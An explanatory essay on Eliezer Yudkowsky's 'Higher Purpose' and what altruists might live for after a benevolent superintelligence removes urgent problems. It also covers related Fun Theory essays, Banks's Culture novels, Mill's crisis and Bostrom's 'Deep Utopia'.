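# Yudkowsky's "Higher Purpose": what altruists would live for once no one needs rescuing

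## The essay and its argument

In *Higher Purpose* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what altruists would live for once a benevolent superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, had solved every urgent problem. A higher purpose is one directed at something outside oneself, such as other people, truth, art or freedom. Many altruists today find theirs in helping people in danger. Yudkowsky hoped for a future in which almost nobody would be in danger, and he wrote the essay to answer the worry that altruists would then have only themselves to care about.

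### Friendly AI and Fun Theory

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is an American AI researcher and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Much of his early work concerned what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence designed to have goals that are good for humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) used "Friendliness" for the objective such a machine should pursue. He also warned that the name "artificial intelligence" was misleading and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. An optimization process in this sense steers the world towards some outcome, and it need not be a person or have any feelings. This matters for *Higher Purpose* because the rescuer that leaves altruists with no one to help may be such a process rather than a person.

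Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's series of essays, from December 2008 and January 2009, on what would make life worth living in a much better world. Its background is a complaint by George Orwell and others that writers seem unable to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the site that now hosts the series, explains that conservatives use the prospect of endless boredom to argue against extending human life, and sometimes against the whole ideal of a better future. Yudkowsky also thought that people who cannot picture a future worth having may lose the motive to work for one.

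Yudkowsky argued that eudaimonia, a life that goes well as a whole rather than one that merely feels pleasant, has many ingredients, including love, learning, challenge and beauty. A utopia that offers only one of them will put people off for good reason. *Higher Purpose* deals with another ingredient, caring about something other than oneself. It is the last essay before the series index in LessWrong's *2009 Articles*, which lists that year's posts in order.

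The essay is dated 23 January 2009 and first appeared on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. On a page of his website that he kept updating after 2008, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls blogging daily on Overcoming Bias from August 2007 through May 2009 and then moving his old posts to LessWrong as seed content. He founded LessWrong in early March 2009, according to the EA Forum, so the oldest comments beneath the essay come from readers of Overcoming Bias. Several of these comments bear on the argument.

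### A cause chosen for its benefits

Yudkowsky starts with advice he dislikes, that unhappy people need a purpose in life and so should pick an altruistic cause to go with their personality, much as they would pick drapes for the living room. He calls a cause chosen this way a "hedonic accessory". He concedes that people who have a purpose in life consistently report greater well-being. He cites no studies for this, though psychologists have run many.

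Yudkowsky objects to the consequences of making happiness the aim. He presumes that a misguided or even harmful purpose cheers people up as well as a good one, because the cheering up comes entirely from believing in it. Someone who took up a cause to feel better then has a reason not to look too closely at whether the work achieves anything, since learning that it doesn't would spoil the feeling. He admits that this is a presumption and offers no evidence for it. But his worry about incentives requires only the weaker claim that the happiness does not depend much on results.

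Yudkowsky's second complaint is closer to a point of logic. Nobody can pursue a purpose outside themselves *in order to* get outside themselves, because they are still thinking about their own condition. To such a person, "the external world is just a stream of victims for you to rescue". Giving up happiness does not help, because a person who sacrifices more to look more virtuous in their own eyes is still focused on themselves.

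Some readers thought Yudkowsky had pressed this too far. Consumatopia, a commenter on the essay, compared a purpose to a scientific hypothesis. A hypothesis may come from an irrational belief and still be true, and a person may have taken up altruism for pleasure years ago and be a real altruist now. That seems right, and Yudkowsky says nothing to exclude it. He shows that a person cannot keep treating a cause as a means to their own happiness and also count as having a purpose outside themselves, however they first came to the cause. Another reader, Tyrrell McAllister, brought up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's advice to find something more important than oneself and dedicate one's life to it. McAllister noted that the future of the human race would qualify, and that it includes the person who serves it. So "outside oneself" cannot mean that one has no stake in the thing.

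### How a real purpose begins

For Yudkowsky, a real purpose begins when someone notices that they care about something outside themselves. His example is a person out walking who passes an elderly woman and realises that a hundred thousand people (his figure) die of old age every day, and that it is an awful way to die. The person sets out to do something about it, without ever asking what they themselves need. Yudkowsky therefore tells readers who want a purpose to stop searching for one, look at things outside themselves, notice when they care, and only then work out how to be effective. In his view, people discover what they care about rather than decide it.

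Yudkowsky writes that today's leading altruistic causes address extreme dangers to a great many people. Aging threatens the old, starvation threatens the poor, and existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects) threaten everyone. Some proposed remedies are powerful enough to solve almost all of these problems. Yudkowsky agrees with others that nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, would do so, but he expects it to create new problems, including unstable military balances and AI developed through brute computing force. In the rest of the essay, he has friendly superintelligence in mind as the remedy.

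Yudkowsky says the machine should fix every fixable problem for which it is "more important for the problem to be fixed immediately" than for people to fix it through their own efforts. He adds that this describes the machine's purpose, "if not the actual decision criterion". That is, he is describing what such a machine would achieve if it worked, rather than giving its builders a rule to program into it.

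The formula compares the harm that delay would do if the machine left a problem to people, including the chance that they never solve it, with the value of their solving it on their own. The machine acts only where the harm is greater. For a child dying of malaria, the harm is enormous, and hardly anyone would think the value of a human solution worth a day's wait. For a student stuck on a proof, or a town deciding how to run its affairs, the balance could easily tip the other way. (Yudkowsky gives no examples; these are illustrations.) The problems left after the machine arrives would be those it cannot fix and those people had better fix for themselves. Yudkowsky had considered how large the value of solving one's own problems can be in an earlier essay of the series, "Free to Optimize".

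### The dilemma and why he thinks it false

For nearly every problem that now moves altruists, fixing it immediately matters far more than having people fix it by their own efforts. A superintelligence meant to fix all such problems would therefore remove nearly all of the problems altruists now work on. Yudkowsky asks whether altruists would then run out of victims to help.

Yudkowsky first gives the reply of an impatient altruist, who is glad that no one would need rescuing and would sooner step in front of a train than ask for more victims to stay occupied. If altruists end up somewhat unhappy, the altruist adds, their unhappiness is small compared with that of a mother watching her child die. Neither Yudkowsky nor anyone in the comments disputes this ranking. One commenter, Z. M. Davis, makes a similar point by quoting the science fiction story "Border Guards", whose narrator grants that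 a world with no more Gandhis or Mandelas has lost something, but asks what great leader would have kept humanity miserable to avoid the loss.

The ranking settles whether the rescue should go ahead, but not whether the world afterwards would lack anything. Purpose affects how happy people are, at least as human beings are now made, so its absence would make them less happy. Altering people until they no longer needed to care about anything but themselves would solve that problem, but Yudkowsky finds the idea "a little sad" because altruism is part of what he values in humanity, and so part of what he is trying to save. He therefore asks, "If you save everyone, have you obsoleted the will to save them?"

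This step depends on a value that Yudkowsky states but does not argue for, and some readers did not share it. A commenter called vroman saw no problem in letting altruism become obsolete. Jeffrey Soreff went further and wanted to bypass the human appetite for causes altogether, keeping the good feelings if possible, because so many causes have proved dangerous to their followers and the people around them. The disagreement is over whether altruism is good in itself or only as a means of getting people helped. If it is only a means, nothing is lost once everyone has been helped, and the essay's problem disappears.

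To those who do value altruism in itself, Yudkowsky answers that they need not choose between a world with victims and a world of self-absorbed people. The dilemma assumes that people in jeopardy are the only thing outside themselves that altruists can care about. He thinks this looks plausible because anyone who looks outward today immediately sees huge numbers of people in danger, and nothing else seems to deserve attention by comparison. If no one were in danger, altruists could still care about friends and family, and about ideals such as truth, art and freedom.

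Three days later, Yudkowsky condensed the essay into the last two entries of *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice for writing fiction about a good future. He added "common projects" to the things people might care about. He also told writers that they could not use a dark lord about to invade and kill everybody, and would have to find something less awful for their characters to care about, which he considered part of the challenge.

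The essay's argument succeeds as an answer to the charge of self-absorption. A single example of something that people care about for its own sake and that isn't under threat would refute the claim that there are none, and most readers can supply several from their own lives.

Yudkowsky writes that altruists may have to get used to a world in which no solvable problem is so urgent that it makes no difference whether a person or an "unperson" solves it. He calls this a major change but declines to discuss it because nobody lives in that world yet. The remark restates his formula in terms of the problems that remain. Once the machine has dealt with everything for which speed counts most, the solvable problems still open are those for which it matters who solves them. He does not say what it would be like to live with only problems of that sort, or whether they could matter to altruists as much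 as rescue does now.

### Rescue people while you can

Yudkowsky ends by saying that, if all goes well, a time will come when someone could search all of civilization and find no one as badly in need of help as dozens of people his readers now pass on the street. His advice to anyone who would like to remember having saved a life is "better get your licks in now". The summary in *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*, by the LessWrong users PeerInfinity, Unnamed, Wellthisisaninconvenience and others, adds that the chance may not last "one way or another", which also covers a future that goes badly.

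Wanting the memory for oneself is a selfish motive, of the kind the essay began by attacking. Yudkowsky admits that it is not the purest motive but allows it because it is useful, and usefulness is what counts at present. He adds that worrying about whether one's motives are high enough would be another way of focusing on oneself. Perhaps a better defence is that this motive gives people a strong reason to check whether they helped. Someone who wants to *have saved* somebody gets what they want only if somebody was in fact saved, whereas a cause that achieves nothing can still give a warm feeling to someone who doesn't check.

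In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Aleksei Riikonen jokingly recast its advice as an appeal to self-interest. He suggested that someone should persuade clever egotists that the rational form of long-term wealth is "good guy points", not money. If civilization survives, people will spend billions of years in a happy world where they can no longer earn such points, which will make the points the scarcest good there is. Historians will study the short period before utopia in detail and compile tables of high scores. The joke relies on a serious economic idea, that a good becomes precious when its supply ends for ever. But the argument works only if the points come from rescue. If people could also earn them through kindness, teaching or making things for others, the supply would continue, and an egotist could put off earning them.

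### Caring, contributing and being needed

The essay leaves unsettled whether that supply would continue. Three relations to something outside oneself are easy to confuse here. A person *cares* about a thing if they value it for its own sake. They *contribute* to it if the outcome would have been different had they chosen differently. They are *needed* if it cannot do without them.

In ordinary life, caring about something, contributing to it and being needed for it do not always occur together. A retired astronomer may care intensely about whether there is life on other planets and contribute nothing to finding out. Someone who cooks dinner for friends contributes to the evening but is not needed, because the friends would have managed without dinner or gone to a restaurant. The parent of a small baby, with no one else in reach, is needed. All three usually occur together in a rescue, which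 may be why altruists find it hard to say which they would miss.

Yudkowsky's list of friends, family, truth, art and freedom establishes that people would still care about things, but not that they could still contribute. A person could care about truth in a world where machines made every discovery, or about a friend whose every wish a machine had already met. Yudkowsky does write that people might still look around "to see what needs doing", thinking more about effectiveness than about how it makes them feel. He assumes that something would need doing and that people could do it effectively, but his argument has not shown either. The formula offers some support, since a machine that followed it would leave people the problems they had better solve themselves. But much depends on whether the machine would step in when people failed. If it would not, the outcome would depend on the people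 involved. If it would, they would decide who solved the problem but not whether it was solved.

Yudkowsky knew that being needed posed a difficulty. In another entry in *31 Laws of Fun*, he cites examples including Iain Banks's Culture novels and warns that most people dislike being overshadowed by vastly superior beings. He suggests either altering people so that they do not mind being unnecessary or keeping the superior beings well away from human affairs. *Higher Purpose* includes neither suggestion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made the question this leaves open a central subject of his book *Deep Utopia*.

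Two early commenters on the essay suggested that altruists could still live for adding to other people's happiness. One, haig, argued that philanthropists could grant wishes once no one needed rescuing, and that many people would come back with more. The other, Abigail, said she enjoyed serving others, and that this service need not be rescue. She could be content to sing something simple acceptably well and give one person a moment's pleasure, without needing to sing better than anyone else. Her example holds up better than haig's if a machine can do everything, because the machine could presumably grant wishes faster than any charity, whereas a listener may want to hear Abigail in particular. If the listener only wants good singing, though, a machine could replace her too.

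## Why Yudkowsky thinks rescue cannot be the lasting point of life

Yudkowsky's deeper reasons for thinking that people need something to live for besides rescue come from essays he wrote shortly before *Higher Purpose*. In *Amputation of Destiny* (December 2008), he describes rescue as a goal that a person finishes. If someone is drowning, getting them out as quickly as possible takes precedence over nearly everything else, and once they are safe, the rescuer is done. Friendship is different because nobody wants to get through one as quickly as possible.

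An altruist who lives only to rescue others is therefore working to end what they live for. Yudkowsky concludes that preventing suffering "cannot provide a lasting meaning to life". He adds that if life had no other point, "you might as well eliminate life and be done".

### Whom the argument refutes

That last remark is a compressed argument. If the absence of suffering were the only thing that mattered, an empty world would be as good as the happiest world imaginable, and better than any inhabited world in which somebody has a headache. Yudkowsky expects readers to find this conclusion absurd and reject the premise.

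One reader objected that the argument works only if non-existence is preferable to existence. But it requires only that, if suffering alone counts, a painless world with people in it and a world without people are equally good. Anyone who prefers the first already values something besides the absence of suffering, which is all Yudkowsky wants to show.

He is arguing against strict negative utilitarianism, the view that the only aim of morality is to minimise total suffering. Its supporters can accept that an empty world would be no worse than a happy one and still oppose any attempt to empty the world, because the attempt would probably cause terrible suffering. Other people hold that morality is about preventing unfulfilled wishes. On their view, creating a contented person does no good, but killing someone who wants to live does harm, so they too can object to eliminating life.

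Most importantly, a person can give priority to suffering without thinking that nothing else has value. Some people would always reduce suffering first, and consider happiness only when choosing between worlds with equal suffering. The argument still has some force against them, since they would have to prefer an empty world to a joyful one with a single headache in it. Others give suffering more weight, perhaps ten times as much as happiness. The argument doesn't work against them, because they can accept a few headaches for the sake of a great deal of love. They can also agree with Yudkowsky about what comes after the last rescue, since the other things they value will guide most of what they do once suffering is rare.

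Yudkowsky left open how rare it should become. In *Serious Stories* (2009), he considers the British philosopher David Pearce's proposal to abolish suffering in all sentient life through genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He thinks Pearce is probably right that it can be done, but he is drawn to an alternative he calls "the path of courage", which would make people stronger and remove only the pain that grinds down and destroys a mind. People would still suffer broken legs and heartbreak, but the pain would not destroy them. He admits that he may favour this path only because it is the smaller change, and the essay ends with "I don't know." If he did choose it, many people would still need their friends to console them after no one needed rescuing.

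### The Culture's need to feel useful

Yudkowsky's example of a society that lives for good works is the Culture, a civilisation in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Its people are healthy and beautiful, can release pleasant drugs into their own bodies at will, and generally live for about four hundred years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and main settlements, and the Culture produces more than anyone could reasonably want. In *Consider Phlebas*, the first of the novels, Banks names one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within, "the urge not to feel useless". It satisfies that desire through Contact, a service that seeks out less advanced civilisations and sometimes interferes in their history. Banks calls these good works the Culture's "sole justification" for its easy life.

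Banks writes in *A few notes on The Culture* that the Culture's humans would find mere enjoyment slightly empty and need Contact to feel "vicariously useful". The word "vicariously" suggests that most of them do none of the helping themselves. They take comfort in belonging to a society that helps others.

Yudkowsky objects that a good life should not need this sort of justification. If life in the Culture is not worth living for its own sake, the Culture should change it. Contact's work supports his objection. If Contact improves other societies by making them more like the Culture, it is hard to see what good that does unless life in the Culture is worth living for its own sake.

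His other objection is that the Minds could do the good works better and faster, so the works can hardly justify the humans' existence. He writes that the Minds do not need the humans, but "the humans need to be needed", and he dismisses the idea of giving people "cute little roles" to supply them with meaning.

Someone who is worse at a job can still contribute to it, though. One reader appealed to comparative advantage, which means that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. (The reader credited Adam Smith, but economists usually credit David Ricardo.) As long as the Minds' time is limited, a human who takes over a task frees a Mind for another. A second reader replied with an example. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can make one of either. A human and a Mind together can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets,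 while two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. If the matter and energy that sustain a human could sustain a second Mind instead, keeping the human would reduce output by almost half. So human work would add something only while Minds were scarce, or while people had some claim to exist that did not depend on their output. In his first objection, Yudkowsky in effect says that people have such a claim.

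Whether a machine's superiority matters also depends on the activity. Another reader recalled a scene in *Look to Windward*, a later Culture novel, in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind replies that it could, but that this doesn't diminish his achievement, just as helicopters don't make it pointless to climb a mountain. That seems right about music and climbing but not about rescue, since a climber lying injured near the summit would want the helicopter.

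In *Why the Culture Wins*, the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) defends the Culture's diagnosis of its own problem, though not its cure. He describes Contact as the "only source of meaning" for many of its citizens. He argues that hobbies cannot take its place because they are optional, and if a person can stop without changing anything, the hobby does not matter. But some hobbies do matter in this sense, since a singer who leaves a small choir changes things for everyone else in it. More troublingly, Heath argues that Contact looks from outside like a way for the Culture to turn every society it meets into a copy of itself. In his account, its war with the Idirans, a religious empire with a similar sense of mission, causes 851.4 billion casualties because defeat would destroy the belief that gives each side its purpose. A novel cannot show that people would behave this way, but it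 vividly illustrates what Yudkowsky feared from people who take up a cause because they need one.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to keep the Minds out of the story. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who defeats the White Witch and could have done so without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. He would prefer that the first superintelligence not be a person or have experiences, and that humans gradually grow into greater minds themselves. Robin Hanson, whose blog carried the essay, complained that Yudkowsky was just publishing his "wish lists". Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what an argument about basic values could consist of beyond describing the things that prompt a preference. Hanson's complaint is fair to Yudkowsky's wish that humans remain the main characters, and another reader pointed out that most people will never be the main character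 anyway. The complaint is less fair to Yudkowsky's two objections to the Culture, because those are arguments.

### Help that leaves room for effort

*Higher Purpose* leaves it unclear whether human effort would still change anything once a machine was available to help. Yudkowsky had addressed this problem three weeks earlier in *Free to Optimize* (2009), which describes two ways help can weaken people. They may rely on it so much that they stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do, or the help may be so thorough that their choices no longer affect the outcome.

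His example of the latter is an AI that wants a certain person to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that the person will earn $999,750, so it gives them the other $250. The person seems to have made 99.975% of the money, but if the AI had predicted they would do nothing, it would have given them the full $1,000,000. A different AI gives the person $1,000,000 regardless of what they earn.

| | Person earns $999,750 | Person does nothing | Difference made by working |
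|---|---|---|---|
| AI that tops up to $1,000,000 | $250 gift, $1,000,000 in total | $1,000,000 gift, $1,000,000 in total | $0 |
| AI that always gives $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 gift, $1,999,750 in total | $1,000,000 gift, $1,000,000 in total | $999,750 |

If the person earns *w* dollars, the total is the larger of *w* and 1,000,000 with the first AI, and *w* + 1,000,000 with the second. The second AI gives more help but interferes less, because every dollar the person earns still raises the total by a dollar.

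This way of counting assumes that the AI's gift would have changed with the person's decision. Someone could instead reason that the AI has already paid the $250 and left, so a person who now stops working ends up with $250. Yudkowsky connects this disagreement with Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put money in a box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone and leave a smaller prize behind. People who take only that box reason as though their choice settles what the predictor foresaw. A person facing the first AI can likewise reason that deciding to be idle would have meant a larger gift.

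A reader of the essay objected that the future depends on the person's choices even with the first AI, because one choice leads to a working life and the other to an idle life, though both lead to $1,000,000. This is a good objection for someone who cares mainly about how they live, but a much weaker one for an altruist, who cares about what happens to somebody else. If a volunteer teaches a neighbour's child to read while a machine makes sure that every child reads equally well by the age of eight, both may enjoy the lessons, but the child would have read just as well by that age without them.

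Yudkowsky does not want people to have this kind of influence over everything. If he were trying to cure cancer, he writes, he would not care how the cure came about or whether he or the AI found it. Earning a living is different, because there he values the process as well as the result. Rescue is like the cancer cure, because the urgency that makes it such a compelling purpose is also the reason to leave it to whoever can do it best. Someone who held back a faster rescuer to do the job personally would be putting their own sense of purpose ahead of the victim's life.

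For everything else, Yudkowsky suggests a world with improved rules and no "meddling gods". He observes that people pray to gods, but they deal with gravity by learning how it works and using it. A superintelligence could likewise give people a kinder world with rules that were stable and simple enough to understand, and then leave them to shape their futures together. He offers this as a minimum that any better proposal would have to match.

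One reader feared that rules that could make life much better would be too complicated for anyone to follow. Yudkowsky answered that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. Another reader wanted "fundamental choices" rather than choices within a scheme an AI had devised, and expected to lose all motivation on learning that someone had made life easier. Stable rules would not satisfy this reader. But nobody now alive chose the laws of nature either, and people still care about what they do within them.

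Promising not to use the machine would not be enough. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky warns that an available shortcut makes a challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse to take it. The volunteer's lessons might feel pointless if the machine could teach the child in a second, even if everyone had firmly agreed not to use it.

### Who decides what to leave to people

Someone still has to decide which problems are mild enough for people to handle. Yudkowsky had already raised this difficulty in *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008). He writes that a benevolent superintelligence might well refuse to fetch someone a banana, and that loving parents may let a child struggle in order to grow strong, but hardly any would let a toddler be run over by a car. Help must begin somewhere between these extremes, and he remarks that even a child can imagine arguing over where.

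The money example shows why the location of that point matters. If an AI sets a floor of $1,000,000 by topping up anyone who has less, a person who would have earned $999,750 gains nothing from a year's work. If the floor were $20,000, nearly all of that work would count. Similarly, a floor for human life that ruled out little besides death and ruin would end rescue and leave people free to affect almost everything above it. One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed roughly this, with accidents, illness, unwanted suffering and asteroids dealt with and people then left to have fun.

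But "unwanted suffering" covers a great deal. Suppose the rules leave heartbreak to the sufferer and their friends. Most people recover, but occasionally someone becomes suicidal. The rules are cruel if the machine lets that person die. But if it intervenes, it has begun to judge individual cases, and people will learn that help arrives when things get bad enough. Yudkowsky considers having the machine conceal how reliable its help is, but rejects the idea because he thinks people want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. The formula in *Higher Purpose*, which weighs urgency against the value of human effort, seems to require the case-by-case judgement that stable rules are meant to avoid, and he does not reconcile the two.

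The floor may also rise over time. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky wonders whether children who had never known a world with cancer or slavery would see heartbreak as the next evil to abolish. If each generation abolished the next evil it saw, people would have less and less to do for one another. Whoever set the floor would also be asking some people to bear a hardship partly so that others could help them, which is close to what the impatient altruist of *Higher Purpose* refused to ask.

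Yudkowsky left these questions to later generations and to novelists. In the last two of the *31 Laws of Fun*, he asks writers for a milder plot than an invading dark lord and says that anyone who wants to confront dangers to the whole planet should look to present-day life. He closes by adding that life will never become boringly easy for characters who can make things difficult for each other. This may be his most useful suggestion about what altruists would do. Even with every disease cured, people would still quarrel, misunderstand each other and want incompatible things, and a machine could not stop that without meddling.

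### What readers proposed instead

The readers who thought altruists would turn to making others happy can answer that this work need not end when rescue does, because joy has no obvious upper limit. haig, who suggested beneath Yudkowsky's essay that altruists could grant wishes after the last rescue, also said that "suffering" would come to mean missing out on unthinkable heights of good feeling. That goes too far, because if missing out on bliss counts as suffering, it becomes another emergency for the machine to fix as fast as possible, and the altruist again has nothing to do. Abigail, who was content to sing acceptably for one listener, avoids this problem because she does not treat her listener as being in need. She also expected to grow wiser as she learned what does and does not please people, so she can keep improving for as long as she likes.

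vroman, who saw no problem in letting altruism become obsolete, gave no reasons, but Yudkowsky's own account of rescue supplies one. If rescue is a goal that people complete, its end is a success, and nobody mourns the skills that went into treating smallpox. A person who wanted others to be safe has what they wanted. This is persuasive about the wish to rescue. It is less so about concern for other people in general, which does not go away when they are safe, as any parent of a healthy child knows.

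When LessWrong users reread Yudkowsky's essays in 2013, one of them rejected the idea of having a purpose in life. This reader had never wanted one, and had helped people only out of care for them. If their brain turned out to become miserable once there were no victims left to help, they wrote, it was faulty and somebody should fix it. There is a good case for this, because people whose happiness depends on the misfortune of others have a stake in that misfortune, even if they never act on it, and most altruists would be glad to lose that stake. The fix would also be much smaller than removing people's need to care about others, an idea that had saddened Yudkowsky. It would remove the misery of having no one to save and leave the caring as it was. Yudkowsky advises changing the world before changing minds, and preferring small changes of mind to large ones, so by his standard this fix would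 be among the easier ones to accept.

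## Bostrom's Deep Utopia and the case that something is lost

The philosopher John Stuart Mill asked himself a version of Yudkowsky's question in 1826, at the age of twenty. He imagined complete success as a reformer and found no joy in it, which left him depressed for months. Chapter 5 of his *Autobiography* is the classic account of such an experience.

### Mill's crisis

Mill had wanted to be "a reformer of the world" since he first read Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, in the winter of 1821. He rested his whole happiness on this aim and thought it secure, because he could always make some progress and could never finish. Then, in a dull mood, he asked himself whether it would be a great joy if every change he hoped for in institutions and opinions could happen at that instant. He wrote that "an irrepressible self-consciousness distinctly answered, 'No!'" He felt he had nothing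 left to live for, though he kept working out of habit.

This is weak evidence about how successful altruists would feel. At the time Mill could hardly enjoy anything, even music, so he would probably have said no to almost any prospect. He was also asking about his own happiness, and Yudkowsky's impatient altruist could give the same answer and still want the reforms. Mill later called his dejection egotistical, but he saw a more general question behind it: whether the pleasures of life, "no longer kept up by struggle and privation", would cease to be pleasures if the reformers succeeded and everyone were free and comfortable.

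Mill began to recover about six months later, while reading the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel. As a boy, Marmontel had lost his father and resolved to be everything to his bereaved family. Mill wept over the scene and felt lighter, because he had found that he could still feel. In 1828 he read Wordsworth. The poems gave him a joy that had nothing to do with struggle and would grow richer with every improvement in people's condition. He seemed to learn from them what the sources of happiness would be "when all the greater evils of life shall have been removed".

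Much of this supports Yudkowsky. Mill knew that concern for others was supposed to be the surest source of happiness, but knowing it "did not give me the feeling". Yudkowsky would expect this of someone who takes up a cause for its benefits. Mill concluded that people are happy only when they fix their minds on something other than their own happiness, such as the happiness of others, the improvement of mankind, or an art they follow for its own sake. That is close to Yudkowsky's list of what altruists could care about once no one needs rescuing.

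The scene that first moved Mill, though, is about being needed. A family has lost its provider, and a boy takes his place. Mill also went back to working for reform while his country still needed plenty of it, so he never found out whether poetry would have been enough once the work was done.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, takes up the case Mill imagined. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, creating a solved world in which technology and good government have removed all practical problems. He calls life there "post-instrumental" because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. The book takes the form of lectures by a fictional older Bostrom, with students who interrupt and object.

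Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* explains that Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In the first, shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work. Bostrom considers this a fairly superficial problem and thinks a culture of leisure could solve it by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, games and conversation. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) cites his observation that children and retired people already live without jobs and nobody regards this as a failure.

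Deep redundancy goes further, because machines do better than people at almost everything, including the work people do to improve themselves. Exercise is unnecessary if tiny robots can condition a body while its owner sleeps, and so is study if an AI can edit knowledge directly into the brain. Anthony Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, an interview for The Independent, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent AI could even build a perfect substitute parent, so that parents would be "slightly harming" their own child whenever they did the job themselves. This is worse for an altruist than giving help that makes no difference, because the kind thing to do would be not to help.

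In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview for the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom compared the necessities of daily life to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. People have always had to earn a living and look after one another, and he wondered what would give their lives shape if they no longer had to.

### Does meaning require producing something?

This worry becomes an objection under the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life. According to Hammerton, Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. People whose efforts are entirely redundant produce no value, so their lives would lack an ingredient of meaning, however happy they were.

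The objection applies to the gap in Yudkowsky's list. People who care about truth or art fail Metz's condition if they add nothing to either because machines serve both better. Metz could agree with Yudkowsky that altruists would not become self-absorbed and still deny that their lives would be meaningful.

How much trouble this causes depends on how one reads Metz. *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, a critical review of his theory, gives a formula that does not mention results. Roughly, a life has more meaning the more a person positively orients their reason towards the fundamental conditions of human existence, which are those that explain many others. Someone who worked hard to understand a deep truth that a machine had discovered might well satisfy this formula. But Iddo Landau argues that Metz's own examples of meaningful lives make the theory "more consequentialist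 than he would like", that is, more concerned with results. On Landau's reading, the objection still largely holds.

Other philosophers disagree about the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) takes "the good, the true, and the beautiful" as the standard examples of what gives a life meaning, and these cover most of Yudkowsky's list. It also describes rival attempts to reduce meaning to a single property, on which the field has reached no consensus. One proposal is devotion to, or awe of, higher goods, and another is making a contribution. A person in a solved world could easily have that devotion or awe but might never manage to contribute.

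### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom first replies that other goods might make up for a lack of meaning. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly and which "might ultimately be the most important single thing". He adds what he calls experience texture, the content that goes with the pleasure, such as appreciating beauty or understanding a truth. People with enhanced minds could have such experiences far more intensely than anyone does now. In this reply, he concedes that something would be missing and argues only that the exchange could be worth it.

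He next proposes artificial purpose, a goal that people adopt to have something to strive for. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole with a club, so picking it up and dropping it in would not count. People in a solved world could likewise adopt goals that rule out using machines as a shortcut. This would give them something to do, but golfers play for their own sake, so goals like theirs would not satisfy an altruist who wants to make a difference to somebody else.

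A purpose that comes from another person is closer to what the altruist wants. Suppose A cares about B and wants B's wishes to come true, and B wishes that A would do a certain thing personally. A machine cannot do it in A's place, so B's satisfaction depends on A, who now has a real reason to act. Bostrom admits that the bare version is "a bit hokey perhaps", but he thinks subtler versions are common. Many traditions survive only if people take part in them, and robots performing the rituals would not count as keeping them up. He also mentions honouring one's ancestors, which would lose its meaning if a machine did it.

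Bostrom's last reply challenges Metz's condition directly. According to Hammerton, Bostrom points out that people could still orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and would have better opportunities to do so than people have now. He asks why this should not be enough. He also develops his own theory, in which meaning comes from a purpose that fills much of a person's life and reaches beyond their everyday concerns, but need not produce anything.

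Religious belief gives this reply some support. Bostrom notes that some traditional conceptions of heaven involve contemplating the perfect goodness of God, which brings love and happiness. Nobody in that heaven improves anything, since nothing in it could be better. If meaning requires producing value, the people there lead meaningless lives, and many believers would sooner reject the theory than accept that. Mill's experience with Wordsworth also supports the reply. But contemplation seems a better substitute for some activities than for others. A physicist whose field is complete can still enjoy the physics, while a nurse whose patients are all well can be glad they are well but has nothing comparable to contemplate.

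### The Everest pledge

In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example of a purpose that comes from another person. A pledges to be sad unless B climbs Mount Everest, and technology can induce the sadness if A can't do it alone. B must now climb the mountain to save A from misery. A agrees to this because giving B a purpose is also a way of making a difference.

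Alexander finds solutions of this kind "a little gimmicky". The pledge does satisfy the formal requirement. A would otherwise be content whatever B did, but the pledge makes A miserable unless B climbs, and nobody can take B's place. But the pledge also created the only danger A was in, and the best B can do is return A to the contentment A started with.

B's concern for A also undermines the arrangement. If B cares about A's happiness, B should ask A to call off the pledge, which would protect A more reliably than an attempt on Everest. B has a reason to let the pledge stand only if B values having a purpose for its own sake, and then B is using A's misery much as Yudkowsky's unhappy people use a cause. The pledge differs somewhat from the "cute little roles" that Yudkowsky dismissed in the Culture, because people give the role to each other and nobody is deceived about it, but the role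 still exists because somebody wanted one.

Alexander suggests a more natural version, a sporting competition that a community cares about, such as the World Cup. Fans want their team to win because they love the team, not as a favour to the players, and the players' efforts determine whether they get their wish. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, gives a similar example. A couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding may be disappointed if an AI writes the speech, even a very good one, because they wanted the friend's own thoughts. This seems a sound answer to the charge of gimmickry, because the couple have an ordinary wish that only their friend can fulfil, and they didn't invent it to give the friend a purpose.

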